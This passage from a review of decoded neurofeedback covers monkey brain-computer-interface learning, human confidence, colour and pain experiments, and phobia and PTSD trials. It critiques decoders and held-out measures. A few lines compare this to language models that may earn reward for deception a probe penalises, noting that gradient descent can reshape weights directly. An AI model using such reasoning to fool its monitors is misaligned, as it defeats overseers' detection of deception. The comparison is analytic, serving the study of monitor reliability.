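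Once the monkey controlled the cursor well, the researchers changed the map in one of two ways. A within-manifold map kept the ten patterns but scrambled their effects on the cursor. An outside-manifold map scrambled which units counted toward which pattern. Suppose activity in units 1 and 3 normally rises together and pushes the cursor left. A within-manifold map might make that joint rise push the cursor up instead. An outside-manifold map might require unit 1's activity to rise while unit 3's falls, which rarely happens naturally.

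Both changes made the monkeys much worse at first. They had 400 or 600 trials, depending on the animal, to learn the new map. They regained good control in the 42 sessions with within-manifold maps, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions with outside-manifold maps. When the original map returned after a within-manifold session, the monkeys were briefly clumsy with it, as people are after adapting to something new. They showed no such clumsiness after an outside-manifold session, which suggests they had learned little or nothing.

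Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of map for initial difficulty, the angle between the old and new maps, and how much individual units would have to change, so none of these explains the difference.

One would expect this if reward works by strengthening fluctuations that already occur. When a decoder reads combinations that rarely occur, reward has little to strengthen. So if a readout fails to improve within a day, the reason may be the decoder more than the learner's effort or ability.

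### Old patterns with new intentions

Learning a within-manifold map could still involve new activity, because a monkey might produce unfamiliar combinations of the ten patterns. The same laboratory examined this in 48 within-manifold sessions, including sessions with a third monkey. After learning, the monkeys' activity covered almost the same range as before, but activity patterns were paired with different movements, which the researchers called *reassociation*. For example, activity that had accompanied an attempt to move the cursor left might now accompany an attempt to move it up. The monkeys did not use the best available strategy, which was to produce new, stronger activity in exactly the directions that the new map read.

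Reassociation also explained how well the monkeys performed. They never fully regained their original speed, and the shortfall was about what would be expected if they could use only their old activity patterns. New patterns would have earned rewards faster, so the monkeys had a reason to produce them. There were faint signs that they had begun to do so, but any new patterns accounted for little of the improvement.

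A decoder fitted before training can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to monitor the brain afterward. Suppose researchers had fitted a second decoder before learning, to infer from motor cortex which way the monkey wanted the cursor to go. After learning, it would often be wrong, even though every activity pattern it read had also occurred before learning. Checking that the activity still looked natural would not reveal these errors.

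How serious this is depends on what the second decoder was meant to read. One proposed explanation of reassociation is re-aiming, in which the monkey learns to issue its old command for "left" whenever it wants the cursor to go up. On this account, the decoder still reads the motor command correctly but no longer reads the goal behind it. The recordings come only from motor cortex, so it is hard to tell from them whether the monkey has a new strategy upstream or the patterns have changed meaning.

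### Activity that the decoder ignores

The cursor moves in only two dimensions, so eight of the ten dimensions of activity have no effect on it. In principle, a monkey could produce any activity in this null space. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, tested hypotheses about what three monkeys did there, using 42 of the within-manifold sessions. They used activity recorded under one map to predict the null-space activity under another. The table gives the average error of each hypothesis, where 0% is a perfect match between the predicted and observed distributions and 100% is a complete mismatch.

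| Hypothesis about the ignored activity | Average error |
|---|---|
| It uses as few spikes as possible | 73.2% |
| Every feasible value is equally likely | 56.6% |
| It stays close to one baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| It varies as before, whatever the decoder is reading | 23.8% |
| It follows the old strategy for the same movement, corrected only where the decoder reads | 17.4% |
| It keeps its old relationship to the activity that the decoder reads | 13.4% |

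The last hypothesis did best in 41 of the 42 sessions. With the amount of data available, even a correct hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7%. It also did well in a harder test, on directions that the first map used and the second did not. The variance of the activity along these directions fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the monkeys had stopped controlling them once they no longer mattered.

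Over an hour or two, the activity that the decoder ignored changed along with the activity that earned the reward, much as h2 fell with h1 in the worked example with correlated fluctuations. This makes it less likely that an animal will change only the part of a pattern that the decoder reads. It doesn't make reassociation less likely, because an animal can produce a complete, natural pattern for a new purpose.

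Hennig and colleagues analyzed only the ten shared dimensions, and only in sessions where the monkey had learned stable control. They note that days or weeks of practice with one map might weaken the coupling.

*Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning* (Bridges, Stickle and Moxon, 2024) gives some reason to expect that learning can narrow toward the neurons a decoder reads. The researchers recorded neurons in both hemispheres while animals learned to control the position of a platform, but the decoder read only one hemisphere. Animals that learned the task first changed their firing on both sides, and later only on the side that the decoder read. This doesn't contradict Hennig and colleagues, because the dimensions their decoder ignored were combinations of the same units that moved the cursor. If the state of interest also depends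 on neurons the decoder doesn't read, later training might raise the decoder's score without affecting those neurons.

Training can also have a side effect that goes unnoticed because it lies in the null space. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys use a familiar map, learn a new one and then return to the familiar one. The monkeys performed as well as before on the familiar map, but their activity while using it had become better suited to the new map, a change the researchers call a "memory trace". Measuring only performance on the familiar map would have missed this change.

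### What changes over days

Sadtler and colleagues suspected that several days of practice might make outside-manifold maps learnable. Oby and colleagues (2019) then trained monkeys over a longer period, with a decoder that encouraged them to generate new activity. According to the researchers' summary, reposted in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), new patterns began to appear over several days and allowed the animals to control the cursor. University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes the link between these patterns and the new behaviour as causal. That is fair, because the experimenters' map turned the patterns into cursor movement, but it doesn't show what changed in the brain to produce them.

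Over hours, then, a better score mostly comes from reusing old activity patterns, whereas over days the brain can also produce new ones. New patterns may let the brain reach states that it couldn't reach by reusing old ones. But researchers fit the decoder to the old patterns, so its score for a new one is an extrapolation, like the high T-shirt scores that the classifier in DecNefLab gave to bags and shoes. Longer training therefore makes it more important to test the state separately. Human DecNef studies also run over several days, but each session has fewer rounds than these monkeys had for learning a single map.

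Some features of neural activity resisted change even when monkeys were rewarded for changing them. Activity in motor cortex tends to pass through its patterns in a characteristic order. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to break this order, for instance by running a sequence backwards. According to Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers took part, the monkeys could not do it, even with visual feedback on how to succeed. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes more cautiously that these time courses cannot change *rapidly*. Perhaps they would change with longer practice, as outside-manifold patterns do.

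Most decoders in this report score a single moment or an average over a few seconds, so their scores don't depend on the order of activity patterns. Two sequences that share a pattern but then lead to different ones can get the same score when that pattern occurs. A decoder that used the whole sequence might distinguish them, but an animal might never learn to produce a target sequence that went against the natural order.

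### From cursors to states such as fear

The papers on coupling and reassociation are better read as several analyses of one body of data than as independent confirmations. Hennig and colleagues reanalysed sessions that the study of reassociation had already used, and two of the three monkeys were the ones in the original experiment by Sadtler and colleagues.

Nearly all of these recordings also come from motor cortex, which has to adapt quickly whenever an animal picks up a new tool or tires a muscle. Areas involved in fear may be more or less flexible. *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed by new skill acquisition of a non-matched sensory task* extends the method to vision. Animals earned rewards for producing a particular pattern in visual cortex, and learning to do so did not disturb the area's existing function. That is encouraging about side effects, but the researchers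 deliberately chose a pattern unlike those that mattered in the animals' home cages, whereas training aimed at fear has to change a response that the person already uses.

A cursor also has no emotional or moral content. The monkeys wanted the juice, and nothing suggests they had any reason to resist the new map. A person with a phobia, however, may have strong reasons to avoid thinking about spiders, and a language model may earn reward for the same deception that a probe penalises. Fetz and Finocchio's work comes closest to such a conflict. Its reward favoured separating the neuron's activity from that of its associated muscles, which the monkey managed in a quarter of an hour.

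The limits on the monkeys' learning do not carry over to language models. The monkeys probably learned slowly outside the manifold because of how their brains were already wired, whereas gradient descent changes a model's weights directly.

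## Laboratory experiments with decoded neurofeedback in people

In people, unlike in the monkeys' cursor task, researchers can compare the decoder's output with a separate test of the state. The decoder may detect a colour, a preference, or a level of confidence or pain, and researchers can then test whether the person sees, likes, judges or feels something differently. Most of these experiments used small groups of healthy volunteers, and five of the early ones had 73 participants in total.

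### Visual sensitivity and liking for faces

Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2011, though Huang later disputed its interpretation. Participants looked at stripes tilted at three angles, and the researchers fitted a decoder that identified the angle from activity in early visual cortex. The researchers then chose one angle as the target. Over five or ten days, participants earned money for activity that the decoder assigned to that angle, although the target stripes never appeared during training.

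Shibata, Lisi and colleagues (2019) report in *Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback* that the decoded likelihood of the target angle rose, and that participants became more sensitive to stripes at that angle but not at the other two. The other two angles serve as a control within each person, since practice, motivation or the hope of improving should have increased sensitivity to all three. Participants did not seem to know what they had learned. When the researchers explained the general purpose and asked them to pick the trained angle out of the three, participants did no better than chance.

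Sensitivity is a demanding held-out measure because it depends on correct answers. Nobody can see stripes better just by deciding to answer differently.

A 2016 experiment decoded people's liking for faces from activity in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Rewarding people for producing the high-preference pattern made them like initially neutral faces more, and rewarding them for the low-preference pattern made them like the faces less. A general improvement in mood can't easily explain these opposite effects from a single region. But the evidence rests on people's ratings, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

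### Confidence changed and accuracy did not

Confidence is harder to isolate, because people are usually surer of what they see clearly. In 2016 Aurelio Cortese and colleagues tried to change confidence without changing perception. They had 17 people watch moving dots, report whether the dots were drifting left or right, and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The task was hard enough that people were right about three quarters of the time. The researchers then fitted decoders to distinguish high from low confidence using activity in one parietal and three prefrontal regions.

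They also fitted a decoder that told leftward from rightward motion. Suppose its weighted sum, s, is positive for one direction and negative for the other, so that its size, |s|, measures the strength of the motion signal. In most of the regions examined, |s| helped predict whether a person's answer was correct. It did not reliably predict how confident the person was. This suggested that confidence depends on something besides the strength of the perceptual signal, and that training might change confidence separately.

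Ten of the 17 participants went on to training. The others could not or would not return, or their confidence was too hard to decode, so the results apply to people whose confidence can be decoded fairly well. Each participant spent two days earning rewards for the high-confidence pattern and two days earning rewards for the low-confidence pattern, at least a week apart, with five people starting on each. All ten took the dot test outside the scanner before and after each two-day block.

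Confidence moved in the rewarded direction in 16 of 20 cases, nine out of ten after training to raise it and seven out of ten after training to lower it. If the direction were random, 16 or more matches would occur about 0.6% of the time. Accuracy on the dot test did not detectably change. Participants earned similar amounts in the two conditions (on average 1,470 yen for raising confidence and 1,550 yen for lowering it), so the pleasure of earning money does not explain the result.

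The evidence for lowering confidence is weaker. Training had less effect in the second week, and the researchers corrected for this by scaling up the second-week changes, which also scales up the noise. Even then, the fall was only just significant (p = 0.047, one-sided). People who were better at producing the high-confidence pattern on the last day of training gained more confidence (r = 0.70), but the low-confidence pattern showed no such relationship (r = 0.08). The experimenters knew which direction they were training, but the participants apparently did not, since five guessed their order of training correctly and four guessed wrongly.

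Participants may have felt more confident, or they may only have given higher ratings. The researchers argue that a habit of giving higher ratings would raise reported confidence for right and wrong answers alike. After training to raise confidence, the increase was significant only for wrong answers. A statistical measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones also fell (p = 0.017), and giving higher ratings throughout should not affect this measure.

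After the training, people judged the dots as well as before but may have become worse at knowing when they were wrong, a side effect that the accuracy test did not detect. The evidence is thin, because this decline was not significantly different from the change after training to lower confidence (p = 0.13).

The researchers proposed a better test that doesn't use confidence ratings. When people combine two sources of information, they tend to give more weight to the one they consider more reliable. Someone who has really lost confidence in their judgement of moving dots should therefore rely on the dots less when a second cue is available. If training changed only the ratings, the weighting should stay the same.

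### Training the same people in both directions

Each participant trained in both directions, so the experiment also gave evidence on whether the changes lasted. *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional confidence changes within single participants* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2017) found that changes in confidence largely lasted through the week between the two blocks, and that the second block had much less effect than the first. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, which describes a public archive of brain scans, lists the 2016 and 2017 papers as a single study, so the 2017 paper is not an independent replication.

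The 2016 analysis estimated that, in the first week, training to raise confidence added 0.37 points on the four-point scale, and training to lower it had about 35% as much effect in the other direction. It also estimated that about 83% of a change remained after the week's break, and that training in the second week had only 19% of its first-week effect. These estimates imply the following path for a person whose confidence starts at 2.00.

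| | Raise first, then lower | Lower first, then raise |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After the first block | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| After the week's break | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| After the second block | 2.28 | 1.96 |

Someone whose confidence had risen would therefore keep most of the increase, even after two days of training meant to reverse it. The exact numbers are not very reliable because they come from ten people. A simpler calculation from the group averages puts the second-week effect at 39% of the first-week effect, rather than 19%.

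Cortese and colleagues interpret the weak second block as interference, in which earlier learning hinders later learning. That is plausible, but no group trained in the same direction twice. Without such a group, we can't tell whether the change of direction weakened the second block or whether any second block would have had less effect, for example because participants were bored. Either way, a researcher can't assume that reversing the reward will undo an unwanted change.

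Interference also complicates experiments that use people as their own controls. If the first treatment persists and weakens the second, the measured difference between them depends on which came first. Cortese and colleagues balanced the order across participants, which prevents a consistent bias but leaves only five people in each order.

The persistence is encouraging for anyone hoping to change a disposition, but the follow-up used the same dot task, so it does not show that people became more confident about anything else.

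### Decoded red and reported red

If training can change confidence, it might also change what people consciously see. Knotts, Cortese and colleagues, in *Multivoxel patterns for perceptual confidence are associated with false color detection*, tested this by rewarding two patterns at once: the pattern for red in visual cortex, and the pattern for high confidence in the parietal and prefrontal regions used before. If R and C are the two decoded likelihoods, the size of the feedback disc was

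0.667 · (R + C)/2 + 0.333 · R · C.

The last term gives a bonus for producing both patterns together. For example, R = 1 with C = 0 gives a score of 0.33, whereas R = C = 0.5 gives 0.42. But participants saw only the disc, so they could not tell which pattern had earned the reward.

Fifteen people trained for three days while looking at striped patterns. The stripes were grey on over 97% of trials and faintly red or green on the rest. After each run of 16 trials, participants said whether they had seen any red and whether they had seen any green.

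Neither decoded score rose over the three days. The average likelihood was 0.47 for red and 0.52 for high confidence, close to the 0.5 boundary between a decoder's two categories. The experiment therefore could not show whether learning to produce these patterns changes perception. Knotts and colleagues suggest that the combined target may have been too complex to learn.

Both patterns still varied spontaneously, so the researchers could compare them with what people reported. In runs with no coloured stripes, the high-confidence pattern was stronger when people said they had seen colour than when they said they had not (p = 0.02, 13 people). The red pattern was no stronger when people falsely reported red, although the colour decoder had separated real red from real green with 71.5% accuracy.

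There are two reasons for caution. Each report covered 16 trials, so a brief illusion on one trial might barely have affected the average score. Most participants had also been more confident about green than about red when the researchers fitted the decoders, so the confidence scores might partly have reflected colour. An analysis that accounted for this tendency no longer found a significant overall difference in confidence scores (p = 0.13), although the association was strongest in the people who favoured green least.

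After training, however, participants' judgements on a test of telling red from green shifted toward red (p = 0.03), while their confidence stayed about the same (2.13 before and 2.18 after). An earlier experiment that rewarded the red pattern alone had found a similar shift, but in that experiment, unlike in this one, the decoded score rose. Knotts and colleagues suggest that pairing the stripes and the reward with occasional, spontaneous red patterns may have been enough to cause the shift. Alternatively, participants began with a bias toward answering green and may have lost it with practice. No group earned rewards for green, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

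The confidence pattern was associated with false reports of colour during training, and only the colour judgement shifted afterwards. Neither decoded score rose, so neither result shows that a rising score changed experience.

### One pain signature fell and another did not

Pain has no correct answers either, but researchers have two established decoders for it. The *neurologic pain signature* (NPS) tracks pain caused by a harmful stimulus. The *stimulus intensity independent pain signature* (SIIPS) predicts differences in pain ratings that remain after accounting for stimulus strength and the NPS. The SIIPS probably reflects psychological influences such as expectation. Both decoders were built from scans of other people, so researchers don't need to fit a new one for each participant.

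In *Modulating Subjective Pain Perception with Decoded MNI-space Neurofeedback*, Berman, Cushing and colleagues randomly assigned nine people to lower their SIIPS score and seven to raise it. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. Training lasted three days, with 128 rounds a day. Before and after training, participants rated painful heat on the forearm from 0 to 100.

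SIIPS scores fell over the days in the group that earned rewards for lowering them. The other group showed no reliable increase. Scores on the NPS, another pain-related pattern, did not change detectably.

In the lowering group, people with lower SIIPS scores rated the heat as less painful on the last day, but the raising group showed no such relationship. This supports a link between the trained pattern and reported pain, but the evidence comes from differences among only nine people. The reported p-value of 0.001 also overstates the strength of that evidence, because Berman and colleagues calculated their estimates by resampling individual trials, and trials from the same person are not independent. Their t-value of 3.27, with six degrees of freedom, would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.017.

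The procedure may also have hidden some of the effect. On both the first and last day, the researchers looked for the temperature each person would rate at about 50. If training had made someone generally less sensitive to pain, the researchers would have chosen a higher temperature the second time, which would have cancelled much of the change. Participants also did more neurofeedback between the heat blocks on the last day, so the ratings may mostly reflect the immediate effect of those rounds.

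Eight of nine people in the lowering group and six of seven in the raising group believed they were learning to reduce pain-related activity, so belief does not explain the difference between the groups. This belief may have hindered the raising group, especially if SIIPS partly reflects expectation.

People saw dots drifting left throughout training. Berman and colleagues expected the training to affect pain only when the dots accompanied the heat, but the dots made no difference. The training may have put people into a general condition that affected their ratings, rather than teaching them to link the dots with a pattern.

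An auditor who checked this training with only the NPS would have found no effect, even in the people who gave the lowest ratings. An independent decoder is useful as a held-out measure only if it tracks the part of the state that training is likely to change.

### Targeted plasticity and its rivals

Shibata and colleagues explain DecNef by *targeted neural plasticity*. In their account, the target pattern already occurs occasionally in spontaneous activity. Reward makes it more frequent, and repetition changes the connections between neurons in the target region, which changes behaviour. The account also depends on the argument, made earlier in reply to Huang, that activity can vary in only a few ways.

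Researchers tested parts of this account on scans from the five early experiments. In the 73 participants, activity in the ventral striatum and putamen, which help to process reward, increased with the size of the feedback disc. This fits reward learning, but people would presumably respond to a larger payment whether or not the target region was changing.

The ten-day version of the stripes experiment offers more direct evidence. Shibata and colleagues split the activity evoked by real stripes into components and ranked them by their contribution to the decoder. The top half of these components accounted for more of the variation in activity on the tenth day of training than on the first (p = 0.037, one-sided). This suggests that training engaged the activity the decoder reads. But the decoder's weights determined which components were in the top half, so the analysis can't show that the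 intended neurons changed.

Critics of older neurofeedback methods have offered several other explanations, and Shibata and colleagues argue that none of them works for DecNef. Their case is strongest against breathing and heart rate, which can raise or lower the fMRI signal across the brain. Suppose a deep breath adds the same amount c to every voxel. The decoder's weighted sum then changes by

c · (w1 + w2 + … + wn).

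In the confidence experiment, positive and negative weights were distributed evenly around zero, so this sum would be small. Breathing won't affect every voxel equally, so some error could remain. But it is hard to see how breathing could improve sensitivity to stripes at only one angle.

A placebo effect is also a poor explanation when participants can't guess the target, or when two opposite targets produce opposite results. Shibata and colleagues add that a double-blind experiment on fear replicated an earlier DecNef result. In the pain experiment, however, participants formed strong beliefs about the purpose of training even though nobody told them their group.

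Mental strategies are harder to rule out. Only two of 90 participants in DecNef studies reported occasionally using a strategy related to the target, and Shibata and colleagues argue that people would remember a strategy that worked. Noisy feedback weakens this argument. One participant in the study by Knotts and colleagues imagined red stripes, which were close to the real target, on two consecutive trials. The feedback disc was fairly large after the first attempt but not after the second. A person could easily abandon or forget a good strategy after such mixed results. Kvamme and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how far such training works without awareness.

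Alternatively, the important change may happen outside the target region. Researchers check for this with a *leak analysis*, which tests how well activity elsewhere predicts the decoder's score. In the confidence experiment, activity in visual areas poorly predicted the scores from the parietal and prefrontal regions, so training is unlikely to have worked by changing early vision. In the face experiment, the analysis detected information about the target in other regions when people rated faces, which shows that it can detect leakage, but it detected none during training. Shibata and colleagues concede that a non-significant result does not prove there was no leakage, and that nobody had directly compared the two conditions.

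A leak analysis is also limited because it only looks for the decoder's information in other regions, and a region could influence behaviour without carrying that information in a form the analysis can detect. The upstream cause that Kvamme and colleagues raised therefore remains possible. But they consider repeated failures informative, because if training reliably changes a brain signal without ever changing behaviour, the signal was probably just a by-product, unless other brain activity compensated for the change.

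Targeted plasticity explains the stripes experiment better than the other explanations, because the benefit was limited to one angle and could not come from a change in reporting. The case is weaker for confidence and pain, where the main evidence is ratings from 10 and 16 people, respectively. Nearly all of these experiments come from an overlapping group of researchers. Mitsuo Kawato, who co-wrote the reports on confidence, colour and pain and the paper on targeted plasticity, is an inventor on patents for the neurofeedback method. That doesn't make the results wrong, but replications by independent groups would add more than further analyses of the same scans.

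### What else changed in the brain

Researchers can use the public archive to look beyond the target regions. It holds over 200 hours of scans from more than 60 people in five experiments: those on faces and confidence, two on colour and fear that targeted early visual cortex, and one that targeted the ventral temporal cortex. In *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*, Arab, Ghassami and colleagues used scans from 45 of these people, nine per experiment. They divided the brain into 116 regions and inferred a connection between two regions when their activity remained related after accounting for all the others. They compared training sessions with the sessions used to build the decoders.

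During training, connections involving control, visual and limbic networks (limbic regions contribute to emotion and motivation) tended to be stronger, while those involving attention networks tended to be weaker. Within the control network, the connections that were both stronger during training and associated with higher scores all involved the posterior cingulate cortex or the precuneus, neighbouring regions near the back of the brain's midline.

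This is compatible with the leak analyses because the two methods measure different things. Information about the target can stay in one region while many other regions help the person earn the reward. The control hub may drive the trained pattern, which makes it a candidate for the upstream cause that worries Kvamme and colleagues. But it can't easily explain the behavioural results by itself. The same hub was associated with success whatever the experiment trained, so it probably reflects learning from feedback in general. Something more specific must explain why confidence rose under one reward and fell under the other.

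Some differences did depend on the target region. Movement-related regions had stronger links with visual, limbic and subcortical regions in experiments that targeted early visual cortex, and with control and attention networks in experiments that targeted higher regions. None of the experiments trained movement, and checking only the target region would not have revealed this difference. It is unclear what the difference means, because the two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

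The word "causal" in the title should be read cautiously. Arab and colleagues inferred the direction of influence from statistical patterns in scans taken two seconds apart, which is slow compared with signalling between neurons, and they relaxed their threshold for detecting delayed effects to find more directed connections. The comparison sessions are a bigger problem, because participants did a structured task in them, such as judging dots, whereas in training they tried out mental strategies to enlarge a disc. Some of the differences in connectivity may come from the change of task rather than from learning. The differences also appeared during training, so they are not evidence of lasting side effects. Resting brain scans before and after training would provide a better test, but Arab and colleagues did not have them for each participant.

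## Placebo-controlled trials and patient studies

Clinicians are interested in decoded neurofeedback mainly because it might reduce fear without frightening the patient. The standard treatment for a phobia is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face the thing they fear. It works well for those who complete it, but Cushing and colleagues cite dropout rates of up to 70%.

A trial of such a treatment has to show separately that the trained signal changed, that other bodily measures of fear changed, and that the person felt or functioned better, because success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next.

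### What each kind of control rules out

Patients often improve during a trial because time passes, staff pay attention to them, or they expect to get better. A waiting-list control group accounts for the passage of time but not for attention or expectation. Neurofeedback researchers use three stricter controls.

| Control | Comparison | What it rules out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham feedback | Some people see feedback from another person's brain or from an unrelated region | Effects of the scanner, the effort, the rewards and the hope of improving | People may notice that they have no control and lose motivation |
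| Bidirectional training | People train the same signal both up and down | Anything that helps equally in both directions, such as a feeling of success | One direction may be easier or more pleasant to train |
| Second target | Each person has two fears and trains on only one | Anything that would reduce both fears, such as time, practice or a better mood | The two fears may differ at the start, and a benefit that spreads to both looks like no effect |

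### Three studies of fear

In *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity* (2016), Koizumi, Amano and colleagues created a new fear in 17 healthy volunteers by showing them red stripes and green stripes and sometimes pairing each colour with an electric shock. Over three days of training, the volunteers earned money when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one of the two colours. The next day, the researchers gave four shocks without warning to revive the fear, then showed both colours again.

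Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Unconscious Neurotherapy for Common Fears*, studied 17 people who already strongly feared at least two kinds of animal but had no diagnosed phobia. A computer chose one of the animals at random as the target, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which.

Fitting a spider decoder normally requires showing someone many spiders, which the treatment is meant to avoid. The researchers tested a method called hyperalignment, which uses other people's brain responses instead. Those people looked at pictures from 40 categories, including spiders. The researchers compared their responses to the other 39 categories with the participant's, and so learned to translate patterns from one brain to another. They then translated the other people's spider decoder for use with the participant. Participants in this study also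 viewed the animals they feared, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of decoder. The translated decoders were 82% accurate, compared with 72% for decoders fitted to a participant's own scans, probably because they drew on data from up to 29 people.

Cushing and colleagues used the same method in people with diagnosed phobias, who saw no pictures of their feared animals while the decoders were being built. They randomly assigned 23 people to one, three or five sessions and analysed 18 of them. They had planned for 30, but the pandemic ended recruitment early.

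| Study | Trained signal | Other bodily measures | Felt fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koizumi and colleagues | Average likelihood of the target pattern rose from 50% on the first day to 59% and 57% on the next two | Skin conductance and amygdala response were lower for the trained colour than for the other | Nobody reported fear during training |
| Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues | Likelihood of the target pattern was above chance | Skin conductance and amygdala response fell for the trained animal only | Ratings did not change |
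| Cushing and colleagues | The target animal's decoder gave higher scores than the other animal's | Amygdala response fell by 0.60 for the target and 0.43 for the other animal; skin conductance was uninformative | Average rating went from 3.6 to 3.9 for the target and from 4.2 to 4.3 for the other animal |

None of the three studies tested whether people would go closer to the thing they feared.

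Scores in the first study rose by only 7 to 9 percentage points, and each participant's scores varied widely, with an average standard deviation of 45 points. Scores between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of at most about 50, so most rounds must have scored close to 0 or 100. Participants usually saw either a nearly full-sized disc or almost none, and training made the large discs somewhat more common.

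This study's control has a weakness because the decoder distinguished red from green. Any activity that scored higher for red scored lower for green, so training toward one colour also meant training away from the other. Some of the difference in fear could therefore arise because participants kept a fear of the untrained colour that they would otherwise have lost. This is less of a problem for the animal decoders, which compared the target with many other categories.

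### How selective was the effect on phobias?

In the phobia trial, the amygdala's response to the target animal fell significantly (p = 0.046). Its response to the other animal fell about 70% as much, but this fall was not significant (p = 0.14). The more relevant test compares the two falls, which differed significantly (p = 0.033).

But this difference depends heavily on the starting responses to the two animals. The average response fell from 0.50 to −0.10 for the target and from 0.31 to −0.13 for the other animal, so the target's average began 0.19 higher and ended only 0.03 higher. Unusually high first measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). The starting gap could be due to chance (p = 0.41), so some of the selective effect may be too.

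This is harder to judge because the computer in this trial targeted the phobia whose decoder was most accurate, rather than choosing at random among a person's phobias. Since everyone saw the same kinds of animal picture twice, familiarity may also have lowered both responses. A sham group would have shown how large that effect was.

Reaction times are consistent with this result but inconclusive. Participants quickly judged whether a pictured animal would fit in their hand, and before training they were slower when they feared the animal. After training, they responded 76 milliseconds faster to the target animal and 43 milliseconds faster to the other feared animal, but the difference between these improvements narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Skin conductance was uninformative because the nine participants with complete recordings showed no clear response to the feared animals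 even before training.

Critics wrote to the journal that the response had increased in a third of the participants and that the largest falls came from outliers. In *Response to: Examining the therapeutic potential and risks of multivoxel neuroreinforcement*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2025) replied that the selective effect remained after they removed the largest fall (p = 0.038). They also argued that we should expect some increases in any group. This seems right, since a noisy measure will rise in some people even if the treatment helps everyone a little.

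The critics also pointed to an apparent increase in the five-session group. The reply says that the groups were too small to compare and that the earlier study of common fears found robust effects with three days of training. But the 2017 preprint of that study describes five days. If the preprint is right, the earlier study is more reassuring about longer training than the reply suggests.

### Felt fear did not fall

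Ratings of fear did not change significantly, as Cushing and colleagues had predicted. The confidence interval for the change in ratings of the target animal runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.86. A large reduction in felt fear is therefore unlikely, at least for pictures seen in a scanner.

They offer two explanations. Photographs may not be frightening enough to reveal an improvement, in which case a live spider would be a better test. Or the training may change automatic responses to threat but not the conscious experience of fear. Some theories of emotion predict this split because they hold that different brain processes produce the two.

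If the second explanation is correct, measuring amygdala activity is a poor substitute for asking people how they feel. The training could still help prepare people for exposure therapy, since calmer bodily reactions might make the exposure easier to bear, but no one has yet shown that it does.

In their reply to the critics, the researchers treated the unchanged fear ratings as evidence that the training worked. They argued that if participants had improved because they happened to meet spiders in daily life, felt fear would have fallen too, as it does in exposure therapy. This is a fair answer to the concern about everyday exposure, but it doesn't rule out familiarity with the pictures, which could lower the amygdala's response without making anyone less afraid.

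It is also unclear how the training might work. In ordinary exposure, part of the prefrontal cortex learns to restrain the amygdala. Koizumi and colleagues found that fear fell more in people whose activity in this prefrontal area was less closely related to the trained pattern (a correlation of −0.52). They suggest that, rather than working like exposure, the money gave the feared pattern a pleasant association. A later comparison of computer models favoured the exposure explanation but was inconclusive.

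### Two trials that measure more than the amygdala

*Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement*, a registered trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, is designed to fill the main gap. The researchers plan to enrol 60 people with animal phobias, excluding anyone who can already touch the feared animal without much distress. They will measure attention, willingness to approach the animal and felt fear, both straight after training and four weeks later.

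They will also test for *mediation*, which means asking whether training changes behaviour by way of the amygdala. In a simple linear analysis,

total effect = direct effect + a · b,

where a is the effect of training on the amygdala's response, and b is the change in behaviour that goes with each unit of change in that response, among people with the same training. Suppose training lowers the response by 0.6 units, and each unit of reduction goes with standing one metre closer to a spider. The amygdala route then accounts for 0.6 metres. If people end up a full metre closer, the other 0.4 metres came from something else.

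If a is large but b is zero, the amygdala has changed without any benefit to behaviour. A large b would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the experimenters assign each person's training but can't control how much each person's amygdala changes. A third factor, such as motivation, could produce both the amygdala change and the bolder behaviour.

The other trial is on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Chiba, Ide and colleagues (2025) published their plan, *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure*, before collecting results. They plan to treat 58 women who developed PTSD after violence by men, targeting the brain's pattern for an angry male face. To fit the decoder without distressing the patient, they show the face to one eye while bright flashing patches shown to the other keep her from consciously seeing it. Until now, only four patients with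 PTSD had received this kind of training, in a pilot study.

Every patient will receive both the real training and a control version, six months apart. The control version rewards a pattern unrelated to fear. The main outcome is a clinician's assessment of symptoms, so this trial will measure clinical benefit directly. The researchers have said in advance that the treatment must lower the symptom score by at least 10 points to count as clinically meaningful.

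Giving every patient both treatments keeps differences between patients from affecting the comparison, but the first treatment may interfere with the second, as seems to have happened in the experiment on confidence. The researchers still cite that experiment as support for this design. They chose the six-month gap because neurofeedback effects can last two to five months. The gap should help, but effects that lasted longer than six months would still make the comparison less clear.

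### Control of the amygdala without relief

Older forms of neurofeedback, which train the overall activity of a region rather than a decoded pattern, have more evidence from patients. In the PTSD trial described earlier, *Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder*, patients listened to recordings about their own traumas and then tried to lower activity in the amygdala. The sham group saw feedback recorded from other patients. The researchers tested both groups on traumatic memories not used in training, which shows whether the skill carries over.

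Thirty days later, amygdala activity during these attempts was 0.28 units lower than before training in the real group and 0.20 units higher in the sham group (p = 0.047). About two fifths of the difference between the groups therefore came from the sham group's increase. The researchers suspect that the sham group lost motivation. If so, some of the real group's apparent skill reflects discouragement in the sham group.

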